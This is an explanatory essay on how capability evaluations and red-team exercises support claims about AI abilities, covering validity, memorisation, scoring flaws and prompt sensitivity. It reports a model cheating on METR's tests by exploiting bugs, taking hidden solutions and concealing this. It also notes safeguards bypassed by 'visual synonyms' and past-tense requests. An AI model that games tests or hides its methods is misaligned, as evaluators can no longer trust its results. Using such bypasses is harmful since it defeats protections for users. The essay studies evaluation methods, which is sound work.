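# What capability evaluations and red-team results establish about a model's abilities

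## What do capability evaluations and red-team exercises test?

Capability evaluations and red-team exercises are the two main ways AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers try to find out what an AI model can do, especially whether it can do anything dangerous. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. A red-team exercise is an open-ended search, by people or programs, for harmful or unwanted behaviour. Both produce a record of particular successes and failures on particular occasions. Companies and regulators infer broader claims from these records, such as that a model can write malicious software or that it cannot help a novice make a weapon. Much of the current dispute about AI testing is about these inferences.

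### Models, products and what "the model" refers to

A language model is a program that has learned from very large quantities of text to produce more text. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The program adds that token to the list and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. The scores depend on the input and on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts in small steps to reduce errors in the output. No one writes the weights by hand, and no one can yet confidently determine a model's abilities by inspecting them, so people have to test the model.

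Developers usually then fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions. They also surround it with software called a scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and repeated steps. Without a scaffold, a model can only return text; it can't search the web or run the code it has written. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers build some into the model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs or monitoring of users' accounts.

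"The model" may therefore mean the weights alone or the whole product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a language model narrowly, as its parameters (the weights) and its architecture. They treat everything else, including the procedure that picks the next token, as background conditions of the test, because researchers routinely vary these conditions and still take themselves to be testing one model.

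Whether to test the weights or the service depends on the risk. A government worried about thieves copying the weights needs to know what they can do under any scaffold, since the thieves would not be bound by the company's filters. If its concern is the public chat service, it needs to know what the service can do with the filters in place. Outside testers cannot always tell which they have examined because, as Harding and Sharadin point out, commercial developers often insert instructions, filters and calls to other programs that the user never sees.

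### Two kinds of test

A capability evaluation may use multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions graded against a rubric, or practical exercises in which the model acts through a scaffold. Cybersecurity testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, borrowed from the training of human specialists, in which the player must find hidden information or get past a system's defences. Researchers can compare models because the tasks and scoring stay the same, and they call a widely shared evaluation of this kind a benchmark.

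*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) refers to the definition of AI red-teaming in a 2023 US executive order, which describes it as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developers. Testers have no fixed list of tasks. They may write their own prompts, have another model generate them, or start by hand and then automate the process to produce more. Red-teamers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that can converse aloud, found instances in which it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Red-teamers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", harmless terms for things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. The first finding concerns the model's behaviour and the second a weakness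 in a safeguard, but neither comes with a success rate like that of a benchmark.

Red-teamers' findings depend on which version of a model they test. Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off between testing early and testing after release. An early version without safeguards shows emerging abilities, but it is harder to use and generally does not show everything the model could do. The released product shows exactly what users encounter, but by then they are already using it.

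### Can, tends to, and can with help

Someone who has tested a model might make any of three claims about phishing emails, which are messages that trick people into giving away their passwords. The first is that the model can write a convincing one. This is a claim about capability, which is what a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. The second is that the model tends to write such emails when a user asks. This is a claim about propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The third is that a petty criminal can run a phishing campaign with the model's help. This is a claim about a person's ability, and researchers use the term uplift for it.

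One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. A model trained to refuse may be able to write the email but almost never do so, while another may comply every time but produce something that fools nobody. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "M is able to" from "U is able to, using M", where M is a model and U a user. They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with the help of a model that could not create it on its own.

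Conversely, a capable model may add little to what its user can do. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. In another study they report, software developers believed that AI was speeding them up, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who have only, for example, internet search, rather than rely on the model's own score.

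*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists propensity evaluations, human uplift studies and red-team testing as separate kinds of work, and it deals almost entirely with capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published it as a guide for outside evaluators.

### From a result to a claim

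An invented example shows how far a claim about capability can be from the result behind it. A team gives a model 40 security exercises. Each contains a small program with a planted flaw, and the model succeeds if it returns a secret string that it is supposed to reach only by exploiting the flaw. It solves 12 of the 40. A regulator sees this result and asks whether the model "can find software flaws". Getting from the exercises to an answer takes six steps, and an error at any of them can make the answer wrong.

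The team has to choose which specific ability to measure. "Finding software flaws" might mean finding the flaw in a short program known to contain one, or finding an unknown flaw in a commercial product with millions of lines of code. If the team leaves the definition implicit, readers will supply their own. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) identifies implicit definitions as a source of ambiguity in AI benchmarks.

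Evaluators then have to turn the ability into tasks, each with a condition for success. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difficulty with the example of Kevin, who claims he can recognise forged Ming vases. Testing him on Yuan vases gives evidence about his ability to recognise Ming forgeries only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike. A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A set of tasks lacks it if, for instance, the model can solve them by a shortcut, such as remembering published solutions from its training data.

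The next step is elicitation, which is everything the team does to get the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing time and further training. If the team does this badly, some of the 28 failures are due to poor elicitation rather than the model's lack of ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance the team obtained and the best obtainable.

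Scoring a model on whether it submits a secret string can misjudge its ability. A model that found the flaw but mistyped the string would get no credit, and one that came across the string in a stray log file would get full credit. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the general point with a hypothetical agent that scores 82% on a benchmark. The score does not show that the agent has 82% of the intended capability until someone has checked that the scoring rule tracks that capability. The paper examines five widely used benchmark configurations and finds no such check for any of them in a form its own model can quantify.

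To answer the regulator, the team must also generalise from the 40 exercises to other tasks. This is difficult because several descriptions fit the same 12 successes, a point that Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The model may be good at finding software flaws, at finding the sort of flaws that people plant in exercises, or at recognising exercises from familiar sources. These descriptions all fit the results on the 40 programs but lead to different predictions about the next real one, and more exercises from the same source might never show which is right. With a human candidate, an examiner can choose between such descriptions by drawing on long experience of which skills tend to occur together in people. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that assumptions of this kind, which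 testers inherited from the study of people, do not match how AI models behave.

Last, the team generalises to other versions of the model. It tested one saved copy of the weights in one scaffold, but the company may release a variant that differs slightly because of further training, compression or some other change. That change may have strengthened or weakened the ability the team tested.

It might seem enough to support each step separately. Reynolds denies this and states the point as a formula:

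$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Evidence may suffice for the intended use of each of two inferences but not for an argument that chains them together, because the conclusion of the first may not be the starting point of the second. For example, one sound study might test a model on its own with planted flaws, and another might test a finished security product, with human reviewers, on a client's code. Both studies could be described as testing "finding flaws", but the first study's conclusion would not be a premise for the second.

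Reynolds's argument is conceptual, and he grants that existing theories of test validity can accommodate it. He cites a case in which the missing link mattered. Vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of invented content because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

### Why the answer matters

Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which contain "if-then" commitments to apply stronger security or restrict access if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. In the same year, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A wrong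 conclusion about a model's abilities can therefore lead a developer to omit necessary safeguards or add unnecessary ones.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. They trace the gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they claim to measure. Second, even a good benchmark score does not by itself predict behaviour in use. In one study, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, no one can think of every failure in advance. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

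A test score can overstate a model's ability if the model has already seen the questions in training, and understate it if the model underperforms during the test. Bengio and colleagues add that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. In the regulator's case, the model may have solved some of the 12 exercises from memory and failed some of the other 28 because of a poor prompt.

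Official guidance does not yet settle such cases. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards institute NIST took comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers the steps from choosing an objective through elicitation to debugging code, but places the interpretation of results outside its scope.

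## When does a success show that the model has the ability?

The natural answer is "always". A model that has found a flaw in a program can evidently find one, and no later failure changes that. On this view a success is an existence proof, and some researchers build the idea into their definitions. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which compares two ways of training models to reason, distinguishes accuracy, the likelihood of a correct answer in a single attempt, from capability, which depends on whether a correct answer exists anywhere among the responses the model can generate. In practice the paper counts a question as within reach if the chance of success per attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. It measures capability by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. For a question that the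 model solves with probability p in one attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, so its pass@100 on that problem is 63%. Pass@k can also rank models differently from accuracy. Suppose one model always solves the first of two questions and never the second, while another solves each in 20% of attempts. The first model is more accurate, at 50% against 20%. But with ten attempts per question, it still solves only one question, while the second model has an 89% chance of solving each.

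Guessing also does well on this measure. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a correct proof or a working piece of malicious software. If a possible success proved an ability, UNIFORM could do everything that a language model can do. Harding and Sharadin conclude that an ability requires some reliability, though how much depends on the ability. For instance, people may be concerned if a model produces hate speech in any situation at all.

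To separate stable capability from lucky guesses, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the model's chance of success is above zero by a sufficient margin. But a threshold on the raw success rate can miss abilities that are rarely used. In *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2023), Mandelkern gives the example of a philosophy professor in the middle of a talk, who is able to take off her shoes and leave the room but is extremely unlikely to do so. Likewise, the success rate of a model trained to refuse reflects its propensity as well as its capability.

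### Reliable success by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin describe what they take to be most practitioners' working assumption, which they call the orthodox analysis. On this analysis, a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it does it reliably across a range of queries. A query is one instance of the task, such as a pair of numbers to add, and the background conditions include the prompt that presents it. A single success, which might be luck, is therefore not enough to show that a model has the ability. A model that refuses may still have the ability, since another prompt may get it to comply reliably.

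They argue that it is still too generous. Suppose Kevin, who claims to recognise forged Ming vases, classifies nearly every vase in a large test correctly. He may have seen the vases before and remembered their labels. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, his high score doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

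In their example, a user asks a language model for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the user had first written "Whatever I ask, output 57", the same answer would still be correct, but it would be no evidence that the model can add. The same goes for a model that is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to output 57.

Requiring the model to succeed reliably across different sums does not rule out these tricks. The prompt is one of the background conditions, and under the orthodox analysis an evaluator may choose a prompt that supplies the right answer to every sum. Any model that could copy a number would then count as able to add.

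Coincidental success also occurs in real tests. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored highly at judging whether a conclusion follows from premises. Three simple rules largely explained its scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers built examples where these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

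### What the model would do if it "tried"

Harding and Sharadin's solution adapts the old idea that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) finds this idea in David Hume. For a model to have an ability, there must be some set of background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds at the task when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin say that a model "tries" when its output is best explained this way, without claiming that the model has intentions.

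The change from the orthodox analysis comes down to one extra term. Let B stand for the background conditions, S for success on a query, T for an output directed at the task, and r for the reliability required. The orthodox analysis and the conditional analysis then require, respectively,

$$\exists B:\ P(S \mid B)\ \ge\ r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists B:\ P(S \mid T, B)\ \ge\ r$$

Suppose a model receives 100 requests for a phishing email, refuses 60, attempts 40 and writes 36 convincing emails. It succeeds on 36% of requests but 90% of attempts. Harding and Sharadin's evaluation protocol discards outputs that are not attempts, including refusals and correct answers the model reached by doing something else. This leaves less evidence, and they warn against claims about a model's ability in a domain where it "tries" on only a narrow range of queries.

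An evaluator therefore needs a way to tell which outputs are attempts. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test. The output must change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. For example, if the evaluator changes "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is 24 + 34?", a model that is adding should give a different answer. If the evaluator asks instead for "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should still be 57.

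If "Whatever I ask, output 57" precedes the question, the model will presumably still answer 57 when 23 is changed to 24. The output does not respond to a relevant change, so it does not count as addition. If the model is instead told to output a random number, replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will probably change the answer, although the sum is the same. The evaluator can also test whether the model is merely repeating the 57 in the first instruction by replacing it with another number and seeing whether the answer changes too. An evaluator would need to make many such changes, since wording alone can alter a model's answers.

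A model can pass the test with wrong answers. One whose sums are consistently off by one could pass, and its wrong answers would then be evidence that it cannot add. Later work on evaluation has taken up the definition, including *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) and *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on assessing awareness in artificial systems.

### Limits and objections

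Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, such as genuine understanding of language and sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. The test also requires varying something irrelevant to the task, but for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input may be relevant. Behaviour alone can never show which explanation of an output is best, so they suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

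Under the criterion in Kalaitzidis's *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), a benchmark fails if a system can satisfy it without the mechanism behind the claimed ability. Harding and Sharadin are more permissive. If Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase, they think it would seem fair to say he can detect forgeries. Their answer seems better for a regulator worried about weapons, because the harm would be the same whatever the mechanism. The mechanism matters when future tasks will differ from those in the test, because two mechanisms that give the same answer on every test item may give different answers on the next real case.

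*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two other definitions, neither of which depends on whether the model is trying. The first limits the claim to a specified set of inputs on which the model reliably behaves as the ability requires. Under the second, a model can add if it contains a circuit (a group of its internal components) that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. The first kind of claim is easier to establish but provides little evidence about new tasks. The second could reveal an ability that no prompt has yet brought out, if someone can find the circuit.

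Philosophers have also objected to the conditional itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Keith Lehrer's example of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. The conditional is true, yet he seems unable to take one. Harding and Sharadin recognise the same difficulty in a hypothetical model whose refusal training worked so perfectly that no prompt ever got it to attempt hate speech. We would want to say that the training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

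Harding and Sharadin suggest that an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues could handle such cases. It requires that some action be "practically available" to the person and that they would achieve the result if they tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this proposal incomplete because it does not explain availability without relying on a notion of ability. For language models, Harding and Sharadin explain availability in terms of probability. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This makes availability measurable, but it also makes ability depend on propensity again. Leaving the room was available to the professor even though she was very unlikely to do it. The difficulty is smaller for a model than for her, because an evaluator can search for a prompt that makes the action likely.

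Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the conditional analysis can imply that only one of two people in a position to save trapped miners is able to do so. He sees no useful sense in which one of them can and the other cannot. He thinks the same problem affects analyses based on a high rate of success, which seem to include Harding and Sharadin's.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a lucky success shows an ability. Anthony Kenny wrote that he could not spell "seize", although he guessed right about half the time. He concluded that a person can do something correctly without being able to do it. Mandelkern argues that ability does not require control. His evidence is the way people judge the probability of statements such as "Susie is able to hit the bullseye on this throw", where Susie is an uncoordinated five-year-old. If he is right, a fluke does show a kind of ability. But his example is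 about one throw, and Harding and Sharadin restrict their analysis to general abilities, which are not tied to an occasion. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release is usually asking about general abilities.

### Answers from memory

A model's other results can also cast doubt on a success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as an underlying property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and describes how researchers estimate it from a system's success rates at different levels of difficulty. If a model solves a hard problem but fails many easier ones of the same kind, such a property is a poor explanation for the success. The evaluator should then consider whether the problem was in the model's training data.

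Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. Kıcıman and colleagues, cited by Harding and Sharadin, studied whether models could reason about causes and found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs. Its correct answers on that set were therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning.

The behavioural test applies here because a memorised answer should not carry over to an unseen problem. In the invented test of 40 security exercises, the team could take one of the 12 programs that the model solved, repair the planted flaw and plant another elsewhere. If the model still reported the original flaw, it would probably be recalling a published solution. The team could also rename the variables and leave the flaw in place. A model that found the flaw by analysing the program should still find it.

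Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it is unclear how much rewording is enough to be sure that a question is no longer the memorised one. Commercial developers mostly keep their training data private, so outsiders typically test for memorisation by giving the model part of an answer and checking whether it can supply the rest. Evidence of memorisation does not prove that the ability is absent, since a model that has memorised some answers may still be able to work out others. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which discusses whether language models have minds, treats a behaviour's failure to generalise as undercutting one reason for attributing a mental capacity, but not as conclusive evidence against attributing it.

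Memorised answers may be all that a user needs. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin works for an auctioneer who shows him only vases he has seen before. He can do that job, although he lacks the general ability to recognise forgeries. The claim that he can detect forgeries is true only in his workplace.

### Tests that reject correct answers

The opposite error occurs when a model succeeds but the scoring rule records a failure. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems. The model changes the code of an existing software project, and automated tests decide whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 problems, or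 roughly one in six of the full 500. The share may well be lower among the other 362 problems, since OpenAI selected for frequent failures.

Scoring faults of this kind hide ability, and the behavioural test does not detect them. The test establishes whether an output is an attempt at the task, while the scoring rule determines whether the attempt succeeded. If a model writes a correct solution and the automated tests reject it, the evaluator sees a genuine attempt marked as a failure, which is the kind of result that should count against the ability. Someone has to check the scoring rule itself to find the mistake. Harding and Sharadin mention another case, in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update because the scoring rule could not handle a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

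OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. This contamination can raise a model's score while the flawed tests lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. They may also affect comparisons between models, because a model that has memorised a problem's published solution may pass a faulty test that rejects another model's original and equally correct solution.

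### Cheating and METR's three figures

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, encountered a third kind of false success in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so the horizon does not describe how long the model can run without stopping (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculated the horizon from how consistently the model finished each one (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

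METR detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the testing software, obtained solutions that were supposed to be hidden and tried to conceal what it had done. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning text, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

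METR usually counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted those runs as successes, the time horizon rose to more than 270 hours. When it excluded them, the time horizon was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports.

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. The estimate of more than 270 hours is far beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure, since even the longest take a person only about a day. Excluding the cheating attempts removed data for several long tasks, which are among the most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower. The figure of 11.3 hours comes from counting every task on which the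 model cheated as one it could not do, although it might have completed some of them honestly.

Counting the cheating runs as successes assumes that any passing result proves the ability. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would exclude those runs, because an output aimed at satisfying the scoring program is not an attempt at the task. Excluding them seems right in principle but may still bias the estimate. If the model cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, the remaining tasks are easier for it than the full set, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high.

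A better remedy would be to fix the bug or remove the hidden solution, then rerun the task. The loophole is irrelevant to the programming problem, so a model that can solve the problem should still be able to do so. This would replace the missing data, but evaluators would first have to find every loophole. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success in all three figures.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most cautious about crediting the model with an ability, because it counts doubtful cases as failures. For a regulator asking whether the model could be dangerous, the same rule errs on the side of reassurance. The cheating is also evidence of an ability that security evaluators look for. A model that extracts a hidden solution has shown that it can find and use a weakness in the software around it, even though it has not shown that it can do the programming.

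## How far does a score hold beyond the tasks and prompts tried?

In the invented test, the model solved 12 of 40 security exercises. Suppose the team has checked the 12 successes and none came from memory or cheating. The 30% score is then accurate for those 40 exercises as the team worded them. But the regulator wants to know how the model would perform on exercises nobody has tried, with users who phrase their requests differently, and on real software.

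### More exercises of the same kind

If the team drew its 40 exercises at random from a large pool, it can estimate p, the share of the whole pool that the model would solve. Chance makes the share solved in a sample, p̂, differ from p. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval, keeps every value of p that is close enough to the observed share, given the number of exercises n:

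$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the model solved 12 of 40 exercises, the interval for the share it would solve across the whole pool runs from about 18% to 45%. The interval narrows slowly as exercises are added, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. If the model solved 120 of 400, the interval would still run from 26% to 35%.

A model that solves nothing has an observed rate of 0%, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

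$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large n and comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After no successes in 10 exercises, the bound is 26%, so the team cannot rule out that the model would solve a quarter of the pool. After no successes in 40, the bound is 7%. To support a claim that the model solves fewer than one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 exercises without a success.

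The same calculation applies when the rare event is an error. Reynolds points out that finding no untraceable citations in 200 legal memos doesn't show that the rate of such memos is zero. By the formula, it could be as high as 1.5%.

Both calculations assume that the exercises are independent random draws. Suppose instead that the 40 exercises are ten programs in four nearly identical versions each, and that the model solves every version of three programs and no version of the other seven. The score is still 12 of 40, but the team has effectively seen 3 successes in 10, and the interval widens to between 11% and 60%. Repeating an exercise improves only the estimate for that exercise. The interval applies only to further exercises from the same pool, not to software flaws in general.

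### Other wordings of the same question

The calculation also ignores the effect of wording. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI test scores, separate this effect from the rest by writing a model's result on question i as

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here θ is the model's underlying performance on the question, s(x) is the effect of the particular wording x, and ε is random error. If the effects of wording averaged out to zero, asking enough questions would remove them. But benchmark developers usually write one wording per question, all in a similar style, so a format that suits a model badly may lower its score across the whole benchmark. Another 400 exercises in that format would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error caused by the format.

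One remedy is to test several wordings of each question. Jo and Wilson then calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its wordings, so that ten wordings of one question do not count as ten questions.

How much wording matters depends on the change and on the model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight widely used benchmarks in ways meant to leave the correct answers unchanged. They added typos and stray spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. In a checked sample, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information.

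The largest drop in average accuracy, about 21 percentage points, occurred when Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B was given the most damaging padding around the prompt. Padding lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 by about 2 points. Errors within words and between them had a more consistent effect, lowering every model's score by 6 to 10 points. All these drops are for the worst variant of each kind of change, so a typical variant does less damage. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step before answering only slightly reduced its average loss under three word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

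A single change also altered the ranking of six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the effect because it counts even one swap between two nearly equal models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, was 0.63 to 0.67 after the team added quotation marks or blank lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 after it split words or put spaces around punctuation.

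To find out how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt, Romanou and colleagues let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then split its variance across questions D and prompt variants P:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much a model's accuracy varies from question to question, and the second how much it varies between forms of the same question. The second term made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The true effect of wording may be smaller, because the team ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance differences between runs.

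Paraphrasing lowered average scores only slightly, by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5. But an average can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. Reynolds cites data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in score was 0.7 percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The median size of the change on individual questions, ignoring its direction, was 6.8 points.

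Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured such changes question by question. They define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly across wordings with the same meaning. A model's accessibility profile is the set of these probabilities for all the questions in a benchmark. One language model wrote the wordings, and others checked that they kept the original meaning. The researchers then tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks, with at least five wordings per question. They called a question "reliable" for a model if it answered every wording correctly, "absent" if it answered none correctly, and "brittle" otherwise.

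For the median model, 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were brittle. The share was 37% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and between 20% and 24% for two sets of mathematics problems and a test of tool use. These shares include questions that a model got wrong in only one of eight wordings, and on multiple-choice tests they probably include some that it guessed.

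Chance differences between runs do not explain most of the effect of rewording. In a separate experiment, Faghih and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, comparing repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness changed more often when the wording changed than when the same wording was repeated. On TruthfulQA, for example, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

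Whether brittle questions matter depends on whether the user needs one success or consistent success. Over k different wordings, the chance of at least one success and the chance of succeeding every time, averaged over all questions, are

$$\text{Access@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-A)^k\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{Reliable@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[A^k\big]$$

Access@k is like pass@k, but each attempt uses a new wording of the question. Reliable@k requires a correct answer on every attempt. Suppose a steady model answers the same half of the questions correctly under every wording, while an erratic model answers every question correctly under half its wordings. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. With five wordings, the steady model scores 50% on both measures, while the erratic model has an Access@5 of 97% and a Reliable@5 of 3%.

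Real differences are smaller. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, 53% ranked in opposite orders on Access@5 and Reliable@5. Part of this follows from arithmetic. With two wordings, the two measures add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one that leads on one measure must trail on the other. Both differences were larger than 2 points and statistically significant in only 8 pairs.

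Access@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, matters more to a regulator worried about misuse, because a malicious user who can recognise a good answer can keep rephrasing the request until the model gives one. When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts over five wordings instead of repeating one, this chance rose by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. The chance that all five attempts succeed, which matters more to a company that plans to use the model's answers unchecked, fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Testers who repeat a single prompt therefore tend to underestimate what a persistent user can get from a model and overestimate how reliable it is.

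Testing more wordings need not require more queries. On five of the six benchmarks, testing two wordings of half the questions measured average accessibility about as precisely as a conventional run measures accuracy. But paraphrases written by a language model are not a sample of what real users type, so even an average over many of them may not match the model's performance in real use.

### From the exercises to the ability

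Better sampling and more wordings provide evidence only about the exercises. To conclude that the model can find software flaws, the team also needs evidence of construct validity, meaning that the exercises measure this ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that psychologists need such evidence because they infer things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits, from imperfect instruments such as survey questions. A mathematics benchmark is likewise an imperfect instrument for measuring mathematical ability. People who want a model to prepare their taxes care about the benchmark only as evidence of that ability.

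Some of the evidence that a score holds more broadly comes from the test's content, which should cover the whole ability and not just the part that is easiest to score. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Even a low score on those benchmarks is therefore not direct evidence that a model lacks these abilities. Poor scoring can also undermine a test. In one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38%, so a model that scored 40% might have shown almost no ability to book flights.

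Evaluators can also compare scores with outside measures. If the security exercises measure the intended ability, models that do better on them should find more flaws in real software. Their scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

This last requirement is hard to meet with language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns applied factor analysis, a method psychologists use to identify the abilities behind test scores, to a large set of benchmark results. The dominant factor seemed to be little more than a proxy for model size. A security benchmark could therefore correlate with success on real software simply because both improve with size, and it would then be a poor guide to the difference between two models of the same size. To address this, Kearns included size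 in the statistical model, which improved its predictions for benchmarks he had held back. His evidence comes from a single leaderboard.

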